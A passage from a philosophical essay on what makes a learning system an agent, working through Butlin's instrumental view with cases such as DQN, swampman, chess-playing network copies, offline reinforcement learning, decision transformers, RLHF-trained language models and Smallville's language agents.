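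The plant benefits from changing colour, but the benefit to that plant doesn't explain why its internal state causes the change. Its flowers would presumably turn pale on schedule even in a greenhouse with no moths. In the bird that learned to peck at red pellets, however, the connection between what it saw and what it did formed because its own pecking got it food. Dretske therefore holds that thought governs the bird's pecking but not the plant's change of colour.

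Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it isn't clear why learning has to set up this connection when evolution or design could do so. The objection is good because natural selection meets something very like Dretske's third clause. If the internal state of the gilia's ancestors had tracked rainfall instead of the season, their flowers would have changed colour at the wrong time and the connection wouldn't have spread. So the state's correlation with the season helps explain why it controls the colour. Similarly, engineers put a temperature sensor in a thermostat because it tracks temperature.

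Butlin calls it a simple but unsatisfying reply that plants and thermostats would be agents if agency didn't require learning. The reply would hardly have troubled Dennett, who was willing to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. Butlin suggests that autonomy might give the requirement some further support, but he admits there is more to say and grants Dretske the point to move on. His case against planners therefore depends on a condition he largely takes for granted.

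His own account of functions suggests a better defence. In natural selection, the feedback changes the population but no single gilia. With a thermostat, the engineer finds out what works. In learning alone, the same individual receives the feedback, changes because of it and then produces the output. If an action must be something an individual does on its own account, this is a reason to treat learning differently from evolution and design. This defence also doesn't depend on how strange it sounds to call a thermostat an agent.

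One problem with this defence is that it excludes inborn behaviour. A young spider can build a web without practice and fit it to the twigs it finds. The web is a means to a later meal, but the spider didn't learn to build it, so on this view building it is not an action. Butlin could say that the spider is an agent because of other things it does, since he holds that some outputs of agents are not actions. But the most elaborate thing the spider does would still be no more an action than its digestion is, which many people who study animals would find hard to believe.

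### After training stops

Engineers often train a network until it performs well enough and then fix its weights. A frozen network of this kind has learned a great deal and may never learn anything again. (The bandit networks that kept adapting with fixed weights are an exception, because they had a memory that DQN lacks.)

Butlin compares two views of such systems. On the capacity view, agents are systems that can learn to produce outputs for their instrumental value. On the history view, agents are systems that perform actions, where an action is an output caused by the right kind of learning. The capacity view implies that DQN is an agent before its first random move and stops being one when an engineer freezes its weights, even if it plays its next game exactly as it would have otherwise.

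He finds the capacity view somewhat attractive but prefers the history view. He argues that agents are interesting because they perform actions, and that a theory of agency needs an account of action anyway because not everything an agent does is an action. History also provides a standard for judging outputs.

The frozen network is a strong case for his choice. A woman who has lost the ability to learn anything new because of an illness may still cook dinner as she learned to years ago. She is obviously doing something, and nobody would need to test her memory before saying so.

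The history view also implies that a system becomes an agent gradually during training. Räz reaches much the same conclusion about his learning defender. Its first output isn't an action, because it depends entirely on a random number and a structure its designers chose. After eight successes with an arrow, the defender makes the correct move nine times in ten, compared with five times in ten for an untrained defender. Learning explains only part of this behaviour, and there is no particular round in which the machine becomes an agent. Räz thinks people are not agents at birth either.

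But Räz only partly agrees with Butlin. The defender gets its reward immediately, and its moves don't affect which arrow it sees next, so it is solving a contextual bandit problem. Räz sees the beginnings of agency in this defender, but on the instrumental view it has none, however long it trains.

Another version of the game shows the appeal of the capacity view. After 250 rounds, the arrows reverse their meaning. The wired defender, which was perfect until then, now misses every attack. Learners that gradually forget what they have learned do less well before the reversal but recover sooner after it. A learner whose weights were frozen at round 250 wouldn't recover at all. How a system will cope with change depends much more on whether it can still learn than on whether it learned in the past.

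However, it isn't always clear whether a system can still learn. Abel and colleagues argue that whether any fixed policy is adaptive depends on which changes one counts. A frozen DQN adapts in the sense that it produces different moves for different screens, but it always makes the same move for the same screen. They conclude that whether something is an agent depends on such choices. This seems too strong, because there may be good reasons to prefer one choice, but anyone who holds the capacity view does have to specify which changes amount to learning.

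The history view has a similar problem about whose learning counts. Engineers often copy trained weights onto other machines. Butlin specifies in a footnote that his claims concern particular implementations of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself, and a copy is a new implementation that has never been trained. Presumably it is still an agent, because training explains why its weights are as they are. But if an engineer copies the tables that R-Max learned in the office into a planner, learning of the right kind explains the planner's outputs too, so it should also be an agent. An identical planner whose programmer typed in the same figures would not be, even though the two differ only in where the figures came from. Butlin doesn't discuss this case.

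### A duplicate made by chance

The best-known difficulty for theories that rely on history is swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson invented in the 1980s. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules there form an exact replica of a living adult. Swampman goes to the original's house and chats with his friends. He behaves just as the original would, but he has never learned anything.

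Butlin holds in a footnote that swampman would not immediately be an agent. Swampman can learn, so he would gradually become one, as DQN does.

This view has some merit. Some ordinary descriptions of people depend on their past, and they don't apply to swampman. He can't remember a childhood, for example, because he never had one, however vivid his impressions of the original's may be. If biological functions come from a history of selection, his heart has no function either. A simpler duplicate in the arrow game also supports Butlin. A defender there can follow only four fixed rules, because each of the two arrows can go with either of two moves, so a defender that gets its rule at random has a one in four chance of playing perfectly. It is hard to see any agency in a defender that gets the perfect rule by luck, although it plays exactly like one that learned the rule and then had its weights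 frozen.

But suppose that swampman, a minute old, sees a car coming and jumps out of its way. Jumping out of the way doesn't seem to require a past, as remembering does. Swampman's brain is in the same state as the original's would have been, so whatever would have led the original to jump is present in him too. The view that he hasn't acted looks even stranger given the working assumption of Butlin and colleagues that consciousness depends only on computation. On that assumption, swampman is as conscious as the original, so he would experience deciding to jump and then jumping, yet he would have performed no action. The two positions are consistent, since agency and consciousness differ, but few people would be comfortable holding both.

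Neither the lucky defender nor swampman has a history, so history can't explain why it is so much easier to deny that the defender is an agent. A more likely reason is that swampman can think about the consequences of his movements and learn from the results. Butlin's main objection to defining action by the reasoning behind it is that DQN reasons too little for this definition to distinguish it from AlexNet. That is an objection to making such reasoning necessary for agency, and it leaves open the view that either the right kind of learning or current reasoning about consequences is sufficient.

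On this combined view, swampman is an agent from the start and a frozen DQN remains one, while AlexNet, the thermostat and the lucky defender are not agents. A planner that calculates as it goes along would be an agent too. Butlin comes close to this view in his conclusion, where he writes that an agent's dispositions must arise from "processes of learning or reasoning" that are sensitive to instrumental value, though his definition still requires learning. The combined view would have to explain what makes a planner's move a mistake, since the planner has no history of learning to set the standard. If the programmer sets it, which is the obvious answer, then the planner's goal comes from someone else, and Dretske required learning so that an agent's behaviour would be its own.

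## A supervised copy of a skilled player

An engineer can copy DQN by recording the move it makes on each of many screens, then training a new network by supervised learning to make the same moves. The new network never receives a score, but if training goes well, it will play as DQN does. Supervised learning can in principle approximate the policy of any reinforcement learner, because a policy is only a function from states to actions. Some people conclude that agency doesn't require reinforcement learning. Butlin accepts that such copies are possible but denies that they are agents.

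### A transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known copy of Stockfish, a chess program that chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. The researchers took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. Their largest network has 270 million weights. To play, it predicts a value for each legal move and makes the move with the highest one, without any search.

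This network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. (On this Elo scale, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent.) *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the label because online ratings run high and nobody has tested such networks at the slower pace of classical chess. Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish at the time limit that produced the estimates. But the network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not simply memorised its answers.

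The network sometimes draws a game it was winning, a weakness that bears on whether it is an agent. It sorts its predictions into 128 bands, and in an overwhelmingly strong position several moves may fall into the top band. The network has no record of its earlier moves, so it may start on one way of winning and then switch to another. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. A system that learned from the results of its own games would have lost reward each time it failed to win in this way. This network's training contained no such feedback, because it treated every position separately.

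### Why Butlin denies that the copy is an agent

The copy is a problem for simpler theories of agency. It has learned to produce its outputs selectively, as Dretske requires. Its outputs are also useful as means to later reward, which is why the original system produces them. Butlin concludes that neither feature alone distinguishes the copy from the original. The difference is that the original's learning responded to how useful its outputs were, while the copy's learning responded only to the labels.

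In the two-state game, a copy of the Q-learner would train on two pairs, "state 1, go" and "state 2, go". Suppose the designers changed the game so that "go" in state 1 ended the episode with no reward, but still trained the copy on the old pairs. The copy would learn the same thing as before, whereas a Q-learner in the new game would learn to choose "quick". The instrumental value of "go" affects the copy only by determining which actions appear in the training pairs. Butlin writes that, for such a system, talk of instrumental value is "an interpretative gloss on the meaning of the target function".

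The chess transformer is a harder case than a network that copies moves, because its labels are estimates of how useful each move is. But its training treats these numbers as targets to predict, just as AlexNet's training treats the label "panda". Ruoss and colleagues shuffled the positions beforehand, so the training could not use their original order. If the labels had been the chance of losing, the same procedure would have taught the network to predict that instead.

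The chess transformer probably fails Butlin's definition, even if it meets the requirement that learning be "influenced by information about" which inputs follow which outputs. A critic could argue that it meets this requirement because Stockfish's estimates surely carry such information in processed form. But the definition also requires the learning process to have the function of promoting reward over episodes of interaction, and the transformer's learning process has the function of matching Stockfish.

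Stockfish fits this argument poorly, though. It searches using rules its programmers supplied, and its evaluation network learned from an earlier version's estimates. On the instrumental view, it is probably a planner and not an agent. If so, its copy could not have inherited agency from it.

### Copies of a reinforcement learner

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, makes a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself. At each move in these games, a search guided by Leela's network explores possible continuations and counts how often it visits each move. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the visit counts and the result of the game. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to train on.

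In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a new network of 191 million weights to make the same two predictions, using stored games from an April 2024 Leela run instead of having it play itself. When the network plays the move it predicts the search would visit most, its rating is 2374, on a scale where the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2299. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), an earlier version of this work, reported that early experiments had found no loss of quality from training on stored games.

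This makes Butlin's distinction harder to locate. He says that in reinforcement learning, sensitivity to instrumental value is built into the algorithm. In Leela's case, that sensitivity must lie in the training loop as a whole, in which the search looks ahead and each round of learning shapes the games used in the next. It can't lie in the step that adjusts the network to match the visit counts, because the copy was trained with the same step, using data from the loop but taking no part in it.

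It is not obvious why this should matter so much when copying weights apparently doesn't. Leela's learning explains the weights of an exact duplicate, but it also explains, through the stored games, the weights of the network that Monroe and colleagues trained. A defender of Butlin can reply that duplicating weights involves no new learning, whereas the second network has its own learning history, which is of the wrong kind. The reply is reasonable, but it means that whether a perfect copy is an agent could depend on how it was copied.

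The same network can also play by evaluating the position that each legal move leads to and choosing the move with the best predicted result. This raises its rating to 2466. It learned these predictions from how recorded games ended, so it is less like a copy and more like a Monte Carlo learner, which Butlin accepts as an agent. It is unclear whether this network also qualifies, since somebody else played the games it learned from.

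### Q-learning from a record

Offline reinforcement learning trains a system entirely on recorded interaction, so the system's outputs don't affect the environment during training. Offline Q-learning applies the usual update to each recorded step.

Suppose that state 2 of the two-state game has a second action, "quick", which ends the episode with no reward, and that some other player has left a record of three runs:

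| Recorded run | Total reward |
|---|---|
| State 1: "quick" | 1 |
| State 1: "go"; state 2: "quick" | 0 |
| Starting in state 2: "go" | 10 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, repeated passes through this record bring the estimate for "go" in state 2 to 10. The estimate for "go" in state 1 depends on the best estimate in state 2, so it approaches 9, while the estimate for "quick" in state 1 approaches 1. The system will so choose "go" twice and collect 10, although no recorded run that started in state 1 earned more than 1. It has joined the first half of one run to the outcome of another, which researchers call stitching.

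Butlin doesn't discuss offline learning. His definition seems to count this system as an agent, because the update uses information about which state followed which action and has the function of raising total reward. But his remark about language models suggests that it isn't one. He says that a system that produces language can't produce outputs for the sake of later ones unless its outputs affected its inputs during training. If he means this to apply to every kind of system, the record of three runs is a counterexample. The offline learner chooses "go" in state 1 because of what "go" makes available in state 2, and it learned this without making any moves.

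The definition is the better guide here. Somebody who has watched other people use a ticket machine, and then presses the buttons in the right order, is buying a ticket on purpose even the first time, although the earlier button-presses were other people's. But we do have to change the requirement that the effects of a system's own outputs helped to shape what it learned. For an offline learner, it must be enough that outputs of the same type had those effects for someone. Mistakes can also persist when a system learns this way. If it overrates an action that the record doesn't contain, the update passes the error back to earlier states, and no trial corrects it until the system starts to play.

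### Decision transformers

A decision transformer learns from the same kind of record in a different way. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer to predict each recorded action from the states and actions before it and the total reward the recorded player went on to collect. When the system plays, an engineer enters a desired total, and the network produces the actions it predicts would accompany that total. Chen and colleagues reported that the system matched or beat the best model-free offline methods of the time on Atari games and several other tasks.

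In the example above, the decision transformer does worse than offline Q-learning. The record contains two runs from state 1, one with a total of 1 that began with "quick" and one with a total of 0 that began with "go". The network will choose "quick" if the engineer asks for a total of 1, but if the engineer asks for 10, it has no example from state 1 to follow, and its choice will depend on how it generalises. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, calls stitching the central limitation of decision transformers and covers several variants designed to overcome it.

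Decision transformers also have a problem when rewards depend on chance. For example, one option in the training record might always give a reward of 5, while a gamble gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recorded run with a total of 10 contains the gamble, so a decision transformer asked to produce 10 will gamble and get an average of 1. It has correctly learned which action goes with a reward of 10, but a system that chose actions for the sake of reward would take the 5.

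On the instrumental view, a decision transformer is probably not an agent, though this is again an inference. Unlike an ordinary copy's learning, its learning takes some account of consequences, because the later reward is one of its inputs. That may loosely satisfy the first part of Butlin's definition of sensitivity, as Monte Carlo control does. But it is trained to predict accurately, and nothing in the training favours more reward over less. If an engineer asks for a total reward of 0, it will produce the actions that led to 0. According to *DT-JEPA* (2026), a later version called Generalized DT accepts other facts about the future in place of reward, such as the states that a run will reach.

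The preference for high reward comes from whoever sets the target. If the designers fixed the target at the highest total on record, the system would come close to Monte Carlo control, and it would be hard to accept one as an agent and not the other. Whether the system counts as an agent therefore depends on whether the target is built into it or supplied by its user.

### Look-ahead inside a copy

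Some evidence suggests that the copies are more than very large collections of reflexes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela network without its search. The network was itself a copy, since its developers had trained it by supervised learning on an earlier model's searches.

Jenner and colleagues picked about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board, so they could alter one square at a time. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly changed position, then copied the activity for a single square from the second run into the first. In the middle layers, the square that mattered most was often the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activity reduced the odds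 of the correct move, on average, by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the square where the first move lands and the squares that differed between the two positions, the most influential other square would lower it only to about 37 per cent. A simple probe could also identify the player's second move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

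These puzzles favour look-ahead, and the experiments followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments and found signs that the network processes information about several lines and about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions.

The network sometimes finds the winning move but chooses another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would make if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move, often a sacrifice, and the final output replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The look-ahead still worked in these positions. In 97 per cent of them, the part of the network that predicts results rated the winning move above the chosen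 one. Reducing the weight the network gave to safety recovered 71.7 per cent of the solutions. When the researchers ran Leela's search on these puzzles, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits, so the puzzles' labels were not at fault.

On the puzzles that the network solves, interfering with the look-ahead changes its choice, so the look-ahead affects what it plays. A chess player who sees a winning sacrifice and loses her nerve is still acting, and a similar lapse by the network doesn't show that it is only imitating.

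On the instrumental view, look-ahead makes no difference to whether the copy is an agent, because training kept it for improving the match with the labels, not for leading to better games. Butlin similarly says that networks that predict words would not become agents by considering later words if they did so only to predict the next one. But this Leela network and the Sokoban player that Bush and colleagues studied both seem to choose moves partly by representing where those moves lead, even though the Leela network learned from labels and the Sokoban player from reward. Butlin's argument against the copy is persuasive when the copy only maps positions to moves, but much less so when it has learned to work out consequences. Anyone who thinks that reasoning about consequences can be enough for agency, however the system learned to do it, should count the Leela network as an agent at least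 in positions where it looks ahead.

### Two systems that behave alike

A more general objection applies whatever happens inside the copy. If two systems would do the same thing in every situation, it seems arbitrary to call only one of them an agent. People usually judge whether an animal is acting by watching what it does, and these two systems would behave identically.

Real copies don't fit this description very well. The chess transformer is weaker than Stockfish and plays indecisively when it is winning. Miłosz and colleagues describe a more general difficulty. A copy makes slightly different moves from its teacher and so reaches positions that were rare in the teacher's games, where its training is least reliable. But a perfect copy is possible in a small enough game, so the objection needs an answer.

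One answer is that matching an agent's behaviour isn't enough to make a system an agent. Chess programmers have calculated tables that give the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. A program that looks up its moves in these tables plays such endings as well as any agent could, but few people would call it an agent for that reason.

Another answer is that the two systems may behave differently once the environment changes and learning resumes. Suppose that "go" in state 2 stops producing reward. The Q-learner will lower its estimates and eventually switch to "quick" in state 1. A copy that continues its supervised training will keep choosing "go" until somebody supplies new labels. The two systems were therefore disposed to learn different things even while they behaved alike.

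This answer works only while each system keeps its original method of training. If engineers freeze both, neither will adapt. Nor is the method fixed in the weights, since an engineer can take a copy and continue its training with reinforcement learning. Miłosz and colleagues did this with the network that Monroe and colleagues had trained. It played against itself without any search, and after each move they calculated

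advantage = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

where v is the network's own estimate of the expected score for whoever is about to move, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. If a player's expected score was 0.6 before a move and the opponent's is 0.3 after it, the advantage is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and training makes that move more likely. Unlike the copy's earlier training on visit counts, this rule uses the position that followed the move.

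After 2,000 steps, the highest-rated version was about 17 points stronger than the original copy. It won 361 games against the original, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues tried many settings, so part of this small gain may be luck. They also gave another copy further supervised training on puzzles alone, which taught it the right answer to each position separately. It then solved 96.8 per cent of a set of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9, but the training had made it worse at whole games, and its rating fell by 258 points.

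On the instrumental view, the network that played against itself began to turn into an agent during those 2,000 steps. Butlin can accept this because his account concerns why a system makes its moves, and after self-play the network made its moves partly because of what those moves had led to in its own games. Someone who judges agency by behaviour will find this absurd, since an opponent would hardly have noticed the change.

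## Language models trained on text, on single replies and on long tasks

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Large language models are often trained first to imitate text that people wrote and then with rewards for what they write themselves, just as the chess network first copied Leela and then played against itself. The stages of training differ in how much the model's outputs affect its later inputs, so a model may fail the conditions for agency after one stage and meet them after another.

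### Predicting the next word

In the first stage, the model learns from a huge quantity of text to predict each word from the words before it. Butlin discusses GPT-3 and PaLM, two models from the early 2020s. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Nobody has to label the text, but the feedback still specifies the correct output, as it did for AlexNet.

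The model's guesses have no effect on its later inputs, so no guess can make a later word easier to predict. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine", and after "is" the model guesses "Lyon". Training makes "Paris" more probable, and the next input still ends in "Paris" because the inputs come from the text.

When people use the finished model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Butlin concludes that the model still isn't an agent, because it never had a chance to learn to use this loop. For agency, he also requires some way of evaluating whole sequences of words.

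The forum post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* reaches a similar conclusion, finding that the training gives models no apparent incentive to develop instrumental skills that span more than one prediction. A model that aimed to predict well over a whole passage would have a reason to write repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Language models do sometimes repeat themselves, but this training can't have taught them to do so in order to make the text easier to predict.

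A model that continues a letter of complaint may still build up to a demand for a refund, because people's letters do. As with the chess copies, the letter writers' purposes affect the model only through its training data.

Looking ahead doesn't by itself make a program an agent. Some translation programs use beam search, which builds several candidate sentences word by word and compares their probabilities before choosing one. Butlin says that the output of such a program is the whole sentence, and that the program doesn't select it for its effects on later inputs. He sees a stronger case for agency in an imaginary chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluates the resulting conversations and chooses its reply accordingly. Its predictions would serve the same purpose as R-Max's learned tables, so learning to predict text could supply part of what an agent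 needs.

### One score for each reply

The next stage often replaces the correct next word with a score based on people's judgements. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which responds to requests. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example replies for the model to imitate. That part was more supervised learning. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a number r that fitted the rankings. The reward model puts the chance that a contractor prefers reply A to reply B at

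1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of 1 therefore means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 means 88 per cent.

The language model then wrote replies of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to raise their scores. This took 256,000 episodes with about 31,000 different prompts. A penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point, so that its aim was to maximise the average of

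r − 0.02 × ln(probability of the reply now / probability of the reply at the start)

A reply that had become 1,000 times as likely would lose about 0.14.

Ouyang and colleagues call this setting "a bandit environment". The model receives a randomly chosen customer prompt and replies, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. More precisely, this is a contextual bandit problem, with the prompt as the context.

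On this description the model is myopic about conversations. Suppose a user asks for a holiday plan without mentioning a budget. A plan based on a guess would score 0.6. Asking about the budget would score 0.4, but would let the model write a plan worth 0.9 on its next turn. Training that ends after one reply favours the guess, even though a real conversation would continue. Contractors might rank the question highly because they can see that it would lead to a better plan, but then the foresight would come from the contractors, as it came from the overseer in MONA.

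### Whether the output is a word or a reply

The same training can also be described word by word, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents both descriptions. In the word-level description, the state is the prompt and all the words so far, the action is the next word, and the reward comes only at the end. Each word changes the next input, so there is an interaction loop within every reply. *From r to Q* (2024) formally defines this description. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for it over the bandit description, which leaves out that language models generate a reply piece by piece.

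Suppose a prompt asks a model for a rhyming couplet, and the reply scores 1 if it rhymes and 0 if it doesn't. The model ends its first line with "day" half the time and with "month" the other half. After "day" it finds a rhyme 80 per cent of the time, and after "month" it never does. Before it chooses between these words, its expected score is 0.4. Choosing "day" raises this to 0.8 and choosing "month" lowers it to 0.

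A word-level method gives "day" credit for the improvement, which is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, although nothing has rhymed yet. To do this it needs an estimate of the expected score after each word, which usually comes from another network. A reply-level method needs no such estimates. It compares the final score with the average and gives every word in the reply the same credit. A successful couplet earns each of its words 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and a failed one earns them −0.4. Averaged over many couplets that begin with "day", the credit for that word is

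0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.4

The two methods change the model in the same way on average, though the reply-level method is noisier. Both make the model use the word "day" more often because of what it makes possible, whether or not the engineers think of words as actions.

In practice, engineers mix the two descriptions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many programs calculate one reward for the whole reply but a separate penalty for each token. InstructGPT's environment was a bandit, but its training also used a penalty for each token and a network that estimated value. It applied no discount (a discount factor of 1), and the textbook reports that virtually all such training does the same because the score is for the whole reply. In the token-level description, a discount factor of 0 would mean that the score trained only the choice of the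 final token.

On the instrumental view, then, whether the model is an agent depends on what counts as one output. If the whole reply is one output, "day" is just part of it, no output follows, and the model is solving a bandit problem. If each word is an output, the model has learned to produce some words for the sake of later ones, so it is an agent. The same question came up with the recommender that chose both of a reader's stories at once.

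*Back to Basics* (2024) defends the reply-level description on the grounds that adding a word to a text has only one possible result. The problem therefore reduces to a bandit that starts with the prompt and ends with the finished reply. This is a sensible way to simplify an algorithm, but it can't settle whether the system is an agent. In Sokoban, any sequence of moves from a given position also has one fixed result. One could therefore treat a complete solution as a single output, but that would hardly show that a Sokoban player isn't an agent.

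A better guide is how the system works. The recommender output both stories at once, whereas a language model takes each word it has written as input before it produces the next. Those words also fit Sutton and Barto's idea of an environment, which includes whatever the system can't change arbitrarily, because the model can add to its text but can't take anything back. A person who composes a couplet in her head is doing something, and she picks the first rhyme with the second line in mind. A model can likewise be doing something even though nothing outside the computer changes until somebody reads the reply.

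So the word-level description seems the right one for judging agency, and InstructGPT is an agent within each reply. Butlin also requires a means of evaluating sequences, which the reward model provides. His 2022 article mentions InstructGPT but doesn't say whether it is an agent. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, his 2024 article on language agents counts chatbots with this kind of training as agents, because the training is sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens. The slides add that the training covers one prompt at a time, not a conversation. InstructGPT's horizon is therefore short, since its replies were limited to about 1,000 tokens.

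### Tasks with many steps

More recent training gives a language model tasks in which something outside the model responds to what it writes. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 500 works on this change. It describes the earlier training on preferences as a "degenerate" decision problem with a single step. The newer training has the interaction loop and discounted reward of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model may receive reward for partial progress as well as for finishing the task.

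In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), an episode begins when the model receives a goal in ordinary language and a first observation, which may be text or an image. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as a tool call or a piece of code. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation. The model receives a reward at the end if it has completed the task. An observation often reveals only part of the situation, so in the formal account in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the model bases each choice on its whole history of observations and actions.

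For example, a model might have to repair a faulty program. In one attempt it opens the error log, finds the cause, changes a line and passes the tests, which earns a reward of 1. In three other attempts it changes lines without opening the log and earns 0. REINFORCE, one of the basic methods that Zhang and colleagues describe, can use the average reward, 0.25, as its baseline. Every output in the successful attempt then gets a credit of 0.75, and every output in the others gets −0.25. Opening the log becomes more likely, although that step did not itself repair the program or earn a reward.

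This resembles Monte Carlo control and meets the instrumental view's conditions at least as well. The dispute about words and replies also matters less here. A model could in principle choose every word of a couplet before writing the first, but it can't choose a repair until it has seen the log. Even if each message counts as a single output, one message still leads to the next.

Zhang and colleagues divide a model's outputs into text, which they say leaves the environment unchanged, and structured actions, which call tools or change the environment directly. The division is useful for programmers, but a model's text can also affect what happens next. Zhang and colleagues list users' messages among the things a model collects as it works, and what a user writes often depends on what the model has just asked. A question in plain text may therefore advance a task as much as a call to a search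 engine.

Some tool calls only gather information, as some pulls of a bandit's arm do. If pursuing a goal required changing the environment, a model would be pursuing a goal when it booked a train ticket but not when it looked up the train time. This seems even less plausible than it did for bandits, since almost any long task involves both finding things out and changing them.

Some projects in this field also train models on problems that aren't sequential. *RAGEN* (2025), a study of training over several turns, includes a two-armed bandit among its environments. The model reads in its prompt that each arm's rewards are related to its name, and has to work out from the names which arm is likely to give higher rewards. A model could learn to do this well from immediate rewards alone, so training that is called "agentic" doesn't necessarily produce an agent.

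Even training on long tasks doesn't turn everything a model does into action. The model may have opened error logs before reinforcement learning began, because people who write about programming recommend it. Text prediction explains this habit if reinforcement learning left it unchanged, but the instrumental view counts it as action if training made it more common because the repairs then succeeded. Penalties like InstructGPT's, which keep a model close to its starting point, make the text-prediction explanation more likely for many outputs. Butlin accepts that systems become agents gradually, and a language model could presumably be an agent when it repairs programs but still mostly an imitator when it writes limericks.

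### Programs that query a language model

Engineers can also build a system that pursues long tasks without training the language model on them. They write an ordinary program that stores information as text, sends some of it to the model and acts on the output. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call such systems "language agents". Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory and a growing record of memories. The program prompts the model to score the memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them and plan the resident's day.

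One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program put this goal and a summary of recent events into the request for a plan. The resident then met everyone in the town, invited them and asked what activities they would like, and the plans reflected their answers.

Butlin doubts whether such systems are so obviously agents. In the abstract of *The Agency in Language Agents* on PhilPeople, he points out that they select their outputs by querying language models. When the program prompts the model for the resident's next action, the model may only be producing a likely continuation of the story. In that case, the resident invites people because characters who plan parties usually do, not because invitations bring guests.

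*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports that Butlin nevertheless favours counting the Smallville residents as agents. He asks whether a system changes itself in response to information about its goals, in ways that make it more likely to reach them over several steps. A chatbot trained only on text is a borderline case, and whether it qualifies depends on how systematically it can learn from the conversation so far. The residents qualify because they store memories, draw conclusions from them and have explicit goals. The clearest case is Reflexion, a design in which the system evaluates its own attempts and uses what it learns.

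This is broader than his 2022 definition, which required a learning process that functions to promote some form of feedback. A Smallville resident has no obvious feedback of that kind. Its memories influence its plans, but it gets no score showing which plans brought the party closer. Reflexion fits the older definition better, because its evaluations can serve as reward. The change also lets a system learn while its language model's weights stay fixed, since the learning can take place in the stored text. Similarly, the bandit networks adapted through their internal activity while their weights stayed fixed.

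Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that language agents have beliefs and desires. They rely on more than one theory of the mind. On one, which they take from Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The resident acts in ways that would tend to produce a party, given what it has recorded about the town. On another, which they associate with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on whether they make sense of its behaviour. The goal of holding a party makes sense of a long series of conversations that would otherwise have little in common.

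They acknowledge that some theories of desire require conscious experience. On one such theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be true, so a system that couldn't be conscious couldn't desire anything. They reply that most theories don't tie desire to consciousness, and that a person could act purely from duty without taking any pleasure in it.

These theories make it easy to have desires, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that some of them also imply that a simple reinforcement learning system has beliefs. A puppet is a harder case, since it may behave exactly as if it wanted something. In *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, they exclude any system whose behaviour is explained in every instance by someone else's beliefs and desires about that behaviour. They think language agents pass this test because no designer has beliefs about each thing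 the agents will do.

But the puppeteer could also be the language model, since the same model answers for all 25 residents of Smallville. If the model has beliefs about what each character should do next, the residents look rather like its puppets. The argument works best if the model has no beliefs or desires of its own, or if it counts as part of each resident. Philosophers have begun to discuss which of these things, if any, is a mind. An abstract on PhilPeople defends three leading candidates: a single running instance of a model, an instance combined with a persona, and a model combined with a persona.

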